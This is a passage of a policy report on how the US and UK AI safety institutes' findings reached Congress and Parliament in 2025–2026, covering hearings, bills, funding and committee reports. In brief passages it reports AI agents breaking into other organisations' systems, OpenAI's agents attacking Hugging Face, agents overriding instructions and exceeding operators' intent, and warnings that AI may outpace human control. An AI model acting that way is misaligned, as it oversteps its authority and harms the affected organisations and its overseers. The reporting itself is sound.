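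On 14 January 2026 he appeared before a House Science subcommittee. Democrats attacked the administration's efforts to stop states and foreign governments from regulating AI (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Members also asked what national law the White House would propose, but he gave few details (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026).

The centre was one of several subjects. Members of both parties asked about the administration's plans for it, ArcaMax reported, and Kratsios celebrated its replacement of the AI Safety Institute and told members it should focus on standards. He also welcomed the administration's order that NIST revise its AI risk framework, which Tabassi had presented to the House as a success in 2023.

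He returned to the full House Science Committee in July, when Obernolte asked him whether the centre had enough resources.

In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also wrote to the White House about AI safety and cyber-attacks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists the recipients as Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of a new White House task force. Arvind Raman, the centre's acting head, was not a recipient.

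### Companies and think tanks at the witness table

Committees have relied on witnesses from outside government at hearings on specific AI dangers. The table lists four House hearings at which members might have wanted someone from the institute. Outside witnesses also testified at a hearing on AI and biology in December 2025.

| Date | Subject | Committee | Witnesses' organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
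| 8 April 2025 | The Chinese developer DeepSeek | Science (subcommittee) | R Street Institute, CSIS, New York University, Institute for Progress |
| 4 June 2026 | AI and cybersecurity | Homeland Security (subcommittee) | Google, Frontier Model Forum, Corridor Security, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| 2 December 2026 | Cyber incidents involving AI | Oversight (two subcommittees) | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Abundance Institute; full list not established |
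| 10 December 2026 (scheduled) | Frontier AI and encryption | Homeland Security (subcommittee) | Dragos, Armadin, Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, AI Now Institute |

The witness list in Hendrix and Lennett (2025), *Transcript*, shows that the CSIS witness on DeepSeek was Allen, who interviewed Kelly. Nobody from the institute appeared, partly because Kelly had left two months before and the centre did not publish its own assessment of DeepSeek until that autumn. But searches have found no later hearing where members could question the staff who wrote the assessment.

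For the June 2026 cybersecurity hearing, the committee's own responsibilities may be the explanation. Two days earlier, President Trump had ordered the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified way of measuring AI's cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models. When the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, described the order in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he did not mention the Commerce Secretary. He said his members would watch how CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, carried out its part.

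Ogles also said that the committee had held roundtables and briefings with the leading AI laboratories. Its witness Chris Meserole represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that those laboratories had set up to work on safety. Members were therefore hearing a lot from the companies whose models the centre tests.

The institute's absence from the 2 December hearing was more surprising. In the previous six months, AI agents from several developers had broken into other organisations' systems, sometimes during tests, and the centre has issued guidance on this problem. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, asked Congress to require tests for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and to give independent evaluators access. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute answered that people had designed the test environments and issued the credentials,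 and that they could be held responsible under existing law. Johnson (2026) reported their evidence in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

Someone from the centre could have told members whether better containment would have stopped the agents, which is relevant to both arguments. The notice of the hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), has no witness list, so an official may have attended. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for 10 December, all from outside government, though committees can still change such a list before the hearing.

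### The bills of 2024 and the House AI Task Force

An administration that creates a body by executive action can also close it. Authorising the institute in law would make it much harder to close. An authorisation sets out a body's duties and how much money Congress may give it, but Congress has to provide the money separately each year.

The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, would have authorised the institute within NIST. Its sponsors included Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Republican Todd Young. Public (2024), which carried the committee's announcement, described the bill's aim as keeping the United States ahead in the global race to develop AI.

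The House Science Committee approved its own version, H.R. 9497, that year, probably at the session covered in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. In October, a technology trade association and Plummer's group wrote to congressional leaders asking them to enact legislation before the end of the year, arguing that it would help American competitiveness and national security, and that other countries were setting up institutes of their own (ITI and ARI, 2024).

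These were reasons for having an institute, and none depended on this one's findings, which is understandable because it was less than a year old. The two 2024 bills are therefore weak evidence that Kelly or her staff influenced legislation, even though both would have given the institute what it needed. The Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting either.

Obernolte co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, which published its report in December 2024. When he later announced a bill to make the centre permanent, MeriTalk wrote that the idea built on the task force's recommendations. Obernolte had also said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* that the task force and the White House plan both supported a role for the centre in developing standards and evaluating frontier models.

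The 2026 bill has a documented origin in the task force, which predates the centre's new name. Institute staff may also have briefed task force members privately, but no account of such a briefing has been found.

### H.R. 9363 and the argument over money

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026. The bill would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has since chosen another name, so the bill as approved would give the centre a fourth name.

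Under Obernolte's bill, Congress could provide the centre with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the centre's 2026 budget but less than the $50 million Locascio requested in 2024, which also had to cover other work. Obernolte thought the amount was "insufficient" for the work the bill gave the centre. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

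| Amount for one year | Source |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for the centre in 2026 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, as the committee approved it |
| $50 million | Locascio's 2024 request, for the institute and the executive order |
| About $80 million | Approximate budget of the UK institute |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

The committee argued more about tactics than about whether the centre deserved the money. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but wanted to avoid one that would "undermine future progress on the bill", and he promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. Lofgren said she would have voted for the $100 million. Obernolte expected to have a better idea of the right number by the time the bill was ready for the full House.

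The centre's head could have helped with this problem by telling the committee how many models staff had tested, how long each test took and what work they had turned down for lack of people. The administration might not have let a witness ask for more money than the president's budget proposed, but members could have worked out a cost from those facts.

A House Science Committee (2026) text dated 16 June, apparently of the same bill, would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department. The study would recommend what further powers and funding the centre should have. The Secretary would have to send any completed study to the relevant House and Senate committees within 30 days.

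A month after the vote, Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He did not endorse $100 million or any other amount. He said the specialists the centre needed could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. Hogarth had described the same difficulty to British peers almost three years earlier.

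### What persuaded the sponsors?

Several things could have influenced the bill's supporters, but some came too late to affect the committee vote. Obernolte announced the bill in January 2026, and the committee approved it in June. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Obernolte told Kratsios the next day that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", and it may have helped the bill after the committee vote.

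The centre's report on DeepSeek appeared early enough to influence legislation. In his opening statement, which appears to be from the January hearing, Obernolte called it a "strong report" and described the centre as a crucial source of technical expertise in government. This is the clearest evidence that the centre's own work reached the sponsor. But he had recommended a similar role for the centre through the task force before the report existed, so the report probably gave him a good example for a case he already wanted to make.

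Chairman Babin did cite a hearing in his case for the package of bills, but it was with a White House official, Kratsios. At the vote in June, he reminded members that they had questioned Kratsios in January about what Congress could do, as recorded in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. He also referred to the White House plan and the size of American investment in AI.

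To grade these by level of uptake, a provision that a committee approves can stand in for a recommendation.

| Possible influence | Where a sponsor or chairman took it up | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Locascio's request for $50 million, May 2024 | Not established | None traced; the institute continued to receive $10 million a year |
| House AI Task Force report, December 2024 | Basis for Obernolte's bill | Recommendation: the committee approved the bill |
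| Centre's DeepSeek report, autumn 2025 | Obernolte praised it when he was preparing the bill | Quoted; a contribution to the bill is plausible |
| Kratsios's evidence, January 2026 | Babin mentioned the hearing before the vote | Quoted, but only in general terms |
| OpenAI incident, July 2026 | Obernolte cited it after the vote | Quoted; too late to affect the committee |
| Kratsios's answer on resources, July 2026 | Obernolte asked for it after the vote | Partial government acceptance: more money, but no amount |

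The table includes no testimony from the head of the institute because none has been found. Kratsios's answer in July gave the administration's view rather than new evidence, but it is the closest thing in the table to a government reply, and it supported the direction of Obernolte's amendment.

The OpenAI incident has had a more visible effect on other proposals. In September, a bipartisan group of House members cited the attack on Hugging Face when they demanded immediate action on AI security (Camden 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). In November, two Democrats and a Republican published the outline of a SAFE AI Act. Johnson reported that it would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks for their models, disclose how far they were using AI to do their own research, and have channels for working with the government and outside researchers on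 safety. The companies involved had disclosed the incident, so these members did not need the institute to tell them about it.

The last confirmed action on H.R. 9363 is the committee's vote in June, and it is unclear whether the full House has since taken it up. Obernolte was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a larger draft bill that would make the centre permanent, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Including the centre in the larger bill could help win approval for it, or could tie it to a much more divisive argument, because state AI laws have supporters in both parties.

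Little time remains to pass either version, because any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be introduced again. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), so Babin would no longer chair the committee. Lofgren's party would, and it could invite the centre's head to explain how much money the centre needs.

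## How did the UK institute's findings reach committees in 2025 and 2026?

At least three parliamentary committees heard about the UK institute's work in 2026, but searches have found no public session at which any of them questioned its staff. Members learned about its tests from ministers, a report the institute had published, documents that AI developers release with their models, and a letter that the prime minister read aloud.

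### A report instead of a witness

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of its test results. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

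The magazine's headline was about safeguards improving, but Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, noticed that testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Both readings can be right, because a new safeguard may be breakable but take much longer to break than the old one. An MP deciding how much to worry would want to know how long the testers had needed, how skilled they were and whether the developers had since fixed the weaknesses.

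A published report has some advantages over a hearing, because the institute's researchers can choose the results and word them carefully, and outsiders can check a politician's claims against it. But the institute is still part of government, and ministers used the launch to make their own case. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of how the government thought about AI.

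But nobody can put a follow-up question to a document. When Onwurah wanted to ask about the broken safeguards, she had to ask Narayan.

### The human rights inquiry

She did so at the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose six MPs and six peers were considering how regulation could protect human rights as AI develops. The inquiry's web page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, gives 5 September 2025 as the deadline for written evidence. The Trends Report came out three months later, so it could influence the inquiry only through a late submission, a hearing or the committee's own reading.

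Nobody from the institute is on the witness lists that searches have found. The Joint Committee on Human Rights began with David Leslie, an academic who studies AI ethics, and Ravi Naik, a lawyer. In December it questioned Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, professors at American universities, according to its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) lists witnesses on 4 February from the regulators for communications (Ofcom), data protection (the Information Commissioner's Office) and equality (the Equality and Human Rights Commission). Google, Microsoft and Meta also sent witnesses.

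These lists may not cover every hearing, and the large body of written evidence the committee published could include something from the institute. The institute's parent department, DSIT, made a submission, and Baroness Chakrabarti quoted a line from it about organisations' responsibility for discriminatory AI outputs, a subject the institute had stopped focusing on earlier in 2025.

When Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system that posed serious risks (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan could think of one obvious example, the legal conditions for using software to make decisions about people without human involvement. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance after a company releases a product.

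Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval first. Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet than a medicine. He said the government had built the institute to assess the large developers' models before release and help them reduce the risks. He called this, combined with enforcement afterwards, "an appropriate starting position".

His answer made the institute sound like a partial substitute for an approval system. The institute can find a danger that a regulator would otherwise discover too late, but the developer can ignore its advice and release the model.

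Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked Narayan whether the broken safeguards left him confident that Britain could cope with frontier AI, whether he planned to give the institute a legal basis, and why the government had changed the institute's name. He answered the question about the name first, cautioning that his account was second-hand because the change came before he took the job. He said the government had wanted the institute to keep national security foremost, and that the new name had probably helped it recruit.

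On the safeguards, Narayan praised the institute's staff and its early work with developers, and said he would "never be in a position of complacency" about the risks. He did not discuss the test results, so the committee learned nothing about them beyond what Onwurah had said in her question.

Narayan saw no need for a new legal basis because the institute already had better access to unreleased models than any comparable body in the world. He promised to keep the matter under review. The chair, Lord Alton, said the committee would want to hear more about that but had to move on. A vote in the Lords then ended the session early, and two remaining questions went into a letter. Alton told Narayan the public should "feel comforted" to have a minister so much in command of his brief.

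Narayan's evidence also reflected his political priorities. He called the talks at the 2023 Bletchley summit a "very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risk, and preferred the attention given to present harms, such as those to children, at a summit he had just attended in India. He mentioned a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but he told members little about the institute's progress in studying whether people could lose control of AI.

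### What the human rights report used

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026, after the Labour MP Alex Sobel had replaced Alton as chair. It called for an AI bill and a single independent body with powers set out in law. That body would be able to test new systems before they went on the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

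The institute seems to have contributed mainly as an example of what AI oversight lacked. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wrote that the institute had no statutory power and that developers dealt with it voluntarily. The committee also found that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release that posed unacceptable risks.

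That last finding appears to come from direct testimony by regulators rather than the institute, with the minister's answers as support. On 25 February Chakrabarti reminded Narayan that the three regulators who had given evidence had told the committee that none of them could approve or reject a new AI product, and Narayan did not dispute it.

The committee also considered whether people can predict or control what AI systems do, a subject the institute studies. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that witnesses had warned about large language models that nobody fully understands, and that the committee cited OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 as an example of AI overriding instructions. The incident happened almost five months after Narayan's hearing, so the example must have come from later evidence or the news. Institute staff could have told the committee whether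 testers had seen similar behaviour under controlled conditions, and how often.

It is not clear whether the proposed body would absorb the institute or work alongside it. The government was due to reply by 14 November. Three days later, Ludlam and colleagues still said a reply was expected, which weakly suggests it was late. It is not known whether the government has replied since.

### What business MPs asked in July

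The Commons Business and Trade Committee came to the institute less directly. For its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work, it started in April 2026 by hearing from Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, who had both given evidence to the Lords inquiry in 2023.

On 8 July the Business and Trade Committee questioned Narayan and two other ministers, Blair McDougall and Kate Dearden. Most of the session in its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) concerned growth, productivity and workers' rights, but Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, asked about the institute.

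He began by wrongly arguing that the institute was not testing any models because it could not force companies to hand them over. Narayan replied that it had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to test models before release, and Britain was the only one of those countries that got to test the leading closed models. Narayan did not rule out legislation but asked why the government should replace a method that was working.

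This is a reasonable argument against legislating for its own sake, but it depends on the companies continuing to cooperate. Later in the same exchange, Narayan called Britain's ability to get access "very tenuous".

Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that its tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because testing time was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, but Maynard had made a narrower point. Testers can examine a model thoroughly without checking the version the company releases, and a late change to the safeguards could make their results outdated.

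Narayan said the evaluations were in the models' "safety cards", probably meaning the developers' system cards. If Maynard's details came from there, the companies had decided how to present the institute's work to the public. They seem to have included at least some of the awkward caveats, since Maynard raised them. But a company has an interest in how its test results look, and an MP who has only its summary can't tell what it left out.

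Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said earlier in the session that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan later told Maynard that Britain got a first look at models "well before deployment". Byrne may have meant access for businesses, in which case both men could be right. Someone from the institute could have resolved this by saying when staff received each model.

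Narayan had argued to two committees that the law should be left alone because voluntary access worked. His assurance held only until September, when Anthropic was reported to have withheld its newest model. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By October, Narayan was reporting access again.

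### From present harms to existential risk

Maynard also quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, which he said the institute, DSIT and other experts had written together. The report concluded that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". He asked what action would be proportionate to that warning.

Narayan answered that this was one of several scenarios, and that existential harm was "pretty low-probability" but serious enough to need attention. He gave no figure for the probability and did not say whether the estimate was his or the institute's. He told the Business and Trade Committee that the institute was examining whether people could lose control of AI, as well as the dangers of cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute passed its findings to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre.

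He also called it the only laboratory in the world to have evaluated models for all of these risks. That claim is doubtful as stated, because the leading developers test for them too. He may have meant the only government laboratory.

Narayan agreed with Maynard that the government could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. He said Britain could not stop capable open models from China either, so it had to make its infrastructure more resilient as well as test models. He considered AI's dangers the most important set of risks facing the country. In February he had been glad to see the international conversation move away from long-term risks.

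The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since cyber-attacks were already happening. But the change of emphasis shows why a minister is an imperfect source for the institute's views. MPs could not tell whether the test results had become more alarming over those months or whether the minister was describing the risk in more alarming terms.

### The meeting Byrne asked for

The committee did try to speak to the institute. In a letter of 7 September to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, Byrne wrote that MPs had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier. The request therefore came within days of the ministers' hearing, where Narayan had offered the committee more detail on the institute's evaluations. MPs may have been taking up his offer.

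The institute did not confirm anything until the week of the letter. It then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne said the evidence was central to finishing the inquiry and told de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date in a week when the Commons was sitting and an answer by 15 September, and sent Narayan a copy of the letter.

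The request came as the institute's staff were changing department and director, which might excuse the silence. It doesn't explain the date, because the Commons publishes its recess dates well in advance.

The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) shows that the chair wrote to the Centre about frontier models on 25 June. The Centre's reply is dated 16 July, three weeks later. The institute took longer than that to offer a date for a meeting with several MPs, though such a meeting is harder to arrange than a letter.

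It is unclear whether de Zoete met Byrne's deadline or whether the meeting happened. He wrote to a parliamentary committee in September about the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1, but that may not have been Byrne's committee. Byrne had asked only "to meet", so any meeting might have been a private briefing with no transcript. In that case, MPs could have questioned the testers freely, but outsiders could not now work out what the MPs learned.

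### "Guardrails for Growth"

Developers gave evidence in October, and the committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, in November. By then the committee had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match a new government department. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

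The committee presented safety partly as economic policy. It used estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It thought smaller firms would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the safeguards, and that Britain could turn its expertise in testing into an export industry.

The report identified ten weaknesses in the country's protections. Four of them closely match what MPs had heard about the institute.

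| Weakness | What MPs had already heard |
|---|---|
| No statutory powers to access models | Narayan's evidence that access was voluntary, and news that Anthropic had withheld a model |
| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | Maynard's point about the final version of GPT-5.5 |
| No powers to halt unsafe development or deployment | Narayan's agreement that Britain could not stop a release |
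| Too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse | Narayan's warning about capable open models from China |

The match doesn't prove that the July session produced these findings. Maynard clearly believed that the lack of legal powers was a problem before any minister answered him. In other sessions, MPs also heard that independent evaluators had no guaranteed access to models. Developers told them that each company judges whether its own systems are safe, and the thresholds differed between companies. The companies' own evidence could therefore have led MPs to Hogarth's conclusion about companies marking their own homework.

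Other weaknesses have little to do with the institute. Whistleblower protection is probably on the list partly because former employees described commercial pressures and restrictive contracts that discouraged staff from speaking up.

### Why MPs wanted a separate regulator

The committee wanted Parliament to create a new regulator alongside the institute. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service if nobody could control the risks.

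One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them. The scientists who run a test also would not have to decide whether a company loses a billion-pound product because of it.

A regulator would be hard to staff. The Society for Computers & Law notes that the institute's work already depends on its ability to attract talent. A regulator that had to challenge OpenAI's engineers would need some of the same specialists, and both bodies would compete for them with the companies they test. The regulator could rely on the institute's results instead, but that would involve the institute in enforcement after all, and developers might become more guarded with it.

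The head of a separate regulator would also be a more independent witness on AI safety than MPs have now. The institute's director would still speak for a minister, so a committee that wanted to know how the institute ran a test could face the same difficulty Byrne had.

The proposal also differs from the human rights committee's, which combined testing and enforcement in one body. Ministers who dislike both ideas could cite the disagreement as a reason for more consultation. The government would normally reply to *Guardrails for Growth* in January 2027, so it is too early to judge its response.

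### Ministers at the other committees

Committees that oversaw the institute's old department also heard from the department's political leaders. The Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that in March the Lords questioned Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, and Lord Vallance, the science minister. On 8 July, the day Narayan met the business committee, the Commons science committee asked Kendall and Emran Mian 105 questions, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

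Mian was a useful witness on the institute's early research in 2023, but by 2026 he was the department's most senior civil servant and had to answer for all of its work. That is a good reason to invite him to a general session like this, but he is further from the tests than the institute's director or research leads.

The searches did not cover the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in 2025 or 2026. This is a significant gap because the institute's work on cyber-attacks and weapons falls within the committee's remit, and the committee might prefer to hear about that work in private.

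### The letter to the prime minister

The institute's own words finally got a prominent hearing on 30 November 2026, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee. He read the MPs parts of a letter he had received over the weekend from de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell.

Its central conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that this could happen on the current course. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham also read out those words and the directors' statement that it was highly uncertain how far AI companies would get in using AI to build better AI. He told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point", which was his own phrase.

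The directors were more definite about safety methods. They wrote that current techniques had significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This claim is about missing evidence, so it can be true even if the methods turn out to work.

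The business magazine Inc. Russia summarised their reasoning more fully. The letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded AI developing a new model entirely by itself. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

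These figures come from the companies. OpenAI's figure also measures how much work agents do rather than how useful it is. A researcher might start a dozen agents and throw most of the results away. The directors acknowledged that much of the data rested on developers' internal assessments. The institute's independent measurements cover cyber tasks instead. It found that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

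The letter's argument applies even if AI does not take over research completely. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and a mistake those models miss could affect the next generation of systems. The directors also warned that companies were using their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some might never go on sale. This weakens the reassurance Narayan gave MPs in July, because testing a model before release does not measure the risks while a company is using it privately.

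They also listed reasons why progress might slow. Companies could run short of computing power or new training data, and models are still poor at interpreting ambiguous results on their own.

In 2024 the Lords committee asked the institute to publish the warning signs of an AI catastrophe. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a report by Politico, the directors warned that signs of AI improving itself might be available only once the process had begun. If they are right, a list of warning signs would be less useful for this danger than the peers had hoped.

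### Who could question the letter?

Burnham's office published the four-page letter the same day, and de Zoete and Burnikell also put it on the institute's website, so anyone could check what he had read out against the original. That gave Parliament more than Narayan's summaries had, because members had to take Narayan's word for the institute's findings.

The letter is dated Sunday 29 November, and GOV.UK lists it as published at 3.24 pm the next day, so the committee had little or no chance to study it before questioning Burnham. He could explain what he intended to do about the warning, but only de Zoete, Burnikell or their staff could have explained how much weight they had put on the companies' figures, or what evidence would have changed their minds.

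Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would seek an international agreement when it hosts the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His four principles were human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The outlet expected the institute to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia reported that planned standards would cover monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management, and that companies would follow them voluntarily.

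Some of this must have been under way before the letter was written. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and he is unlikely to have designed a cabinet committee and a G20 programme overnight. The institute may well have influenced those plans through earlier private advice. In that case, the letter put on record a view that the government had already acted on.

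Burnham told the committee that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and he praised Narayan for raising everyone's understanding of the issues within a few months. Narayan could draw on the institute's briefings, so its findings may have had more effect through him inside government than through any committee.

### How far each claim got

The grades below use the five levels of uptake. The table separates a single member mentioning a claim in a question from a committee quoting it in a report, because the mention is weaker uptake.

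| Claim | How it reached Parliament | Who answered questions about it | Furthest point traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried | The institute's Trends Report | Narayan | One member's question |
| The institute could not fully check some new models | Probably developers' own documents | Narayan | One member's question; may have contributed to a finding in *Guardrails for Growth* |
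| AI could cause existential harm without government action | *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the institute helped to write | Narayan | One member's question; he agreed but thought it improbable |
| The institute has no legal right to test models | Ministers and other witnesses | Narayan | Recommendation, in two committee reports |
| AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | The directors' letter, which Burnham read out | Burnham | Partly accepted by government: a cabinet committee and voluntary standards |

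The two inquiries made the most use of a claim about the institute's legal position, which members could have found in any description of the institute. Its test results came up in questions from two MPs, Onwurah and Maynard, but it is unclear whether the inquiries used them beyond that.

Unusually, Burnham had accepted the letter's conclusion before the Liaison Committee heard it, so the conclusion reached the fourth level without a committee adopting it or recommending anything. Nothing in the table has become law. A private member's bill on superintelligence was before Parliament that autumn, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

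## Did appearances fall after the 2025 change of focus?

Known appearances by the institutes' leaders did not fall after the changes of 2025. In Britain, searches have found one appearance before the UK institute was renamed and one since. In the United States, they have found none in either period. These are minimum counts, and they are too small to rule out a real fall or rise.

The account of 2026 above needs correcting, because the searches behind it missed a later British appearance. On 13 October 2026 Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, answered questions from Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him on the last of three panels that afternoon, and its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published the next day, confirms that the institute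 took part.

De Zoete acknowledged that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even one it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). He said it does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, who was on the same panel, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now. MPs therefore heard about the institute's lack of powers from its director, as well as from ministers, five weeks before they published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

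### Who spoke to British committees

| Date | Committee | Speaker | Office held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders of the institute or Taskforce** | | | |
| 12 September 2023 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Ian Hogarth | Chair, Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 13 October 2026 | Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Henry de Zoete | Director, AI Security Institute |
| **Other people speaking about the institute** | | | |
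| 8 November 2023 | Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Matt Clifford and Emran Mian | Prime minister's representative for the AI summit; director general, DSIT |
| 28 November 2023 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Dame Angela McLean | Government chief scientific adviser |
| 28 November 2023 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Viscount Camrose, with officials | Minister for AI |
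| 13 December 2023 | Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Michelle Donelan | Science secretary |
| 25 February 2026 | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI |
| 8 July 2026 | Commons Business and Trade Committee | Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI |
| 13 October 2026 (with de Zoete) | Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Cat Little | Permanent secretary, Cabinet Office |
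| 30 November 2026 | Liaison Committee | Andy Burnham | Prime minister |

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former research director, was due to give evidence two hours before de Zoete. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) listed him among the institute's notable recruits. By October 2026 he was chief scientist at Resolution, so he does not count as an institute official. Including him would not change the number of sessions.

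The table leaves out three sessions about the science department as a whole, because it is unclear how much ministers said about the institute. The Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024) records the earliest, Peter Kyle's first committee appearance as science secretary, on 5 November 2024. In the other two, Liz Kendall, a later science secretary, appeared before the Lords in March 2026 and the Commons that July.

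Parliament received written information in both periods. Ministers wrote to the Commons science committee about the institute in February and March 2024 and again in January 2025. After the institute was renamed, Kyle sent a letter explaining the change, the department made a submission to the human rights inquiry, and de Zoete wrote to a committee in September 2026.

On 7 September, the day Byrne complained to de Zoete about the wait for a meeting, the minister also reported the institute's results directly to the Commons. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. He also listed the institute among the organisations whose own AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended over the summer. MPs would have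 had good reason to ask the institute's staff about that.

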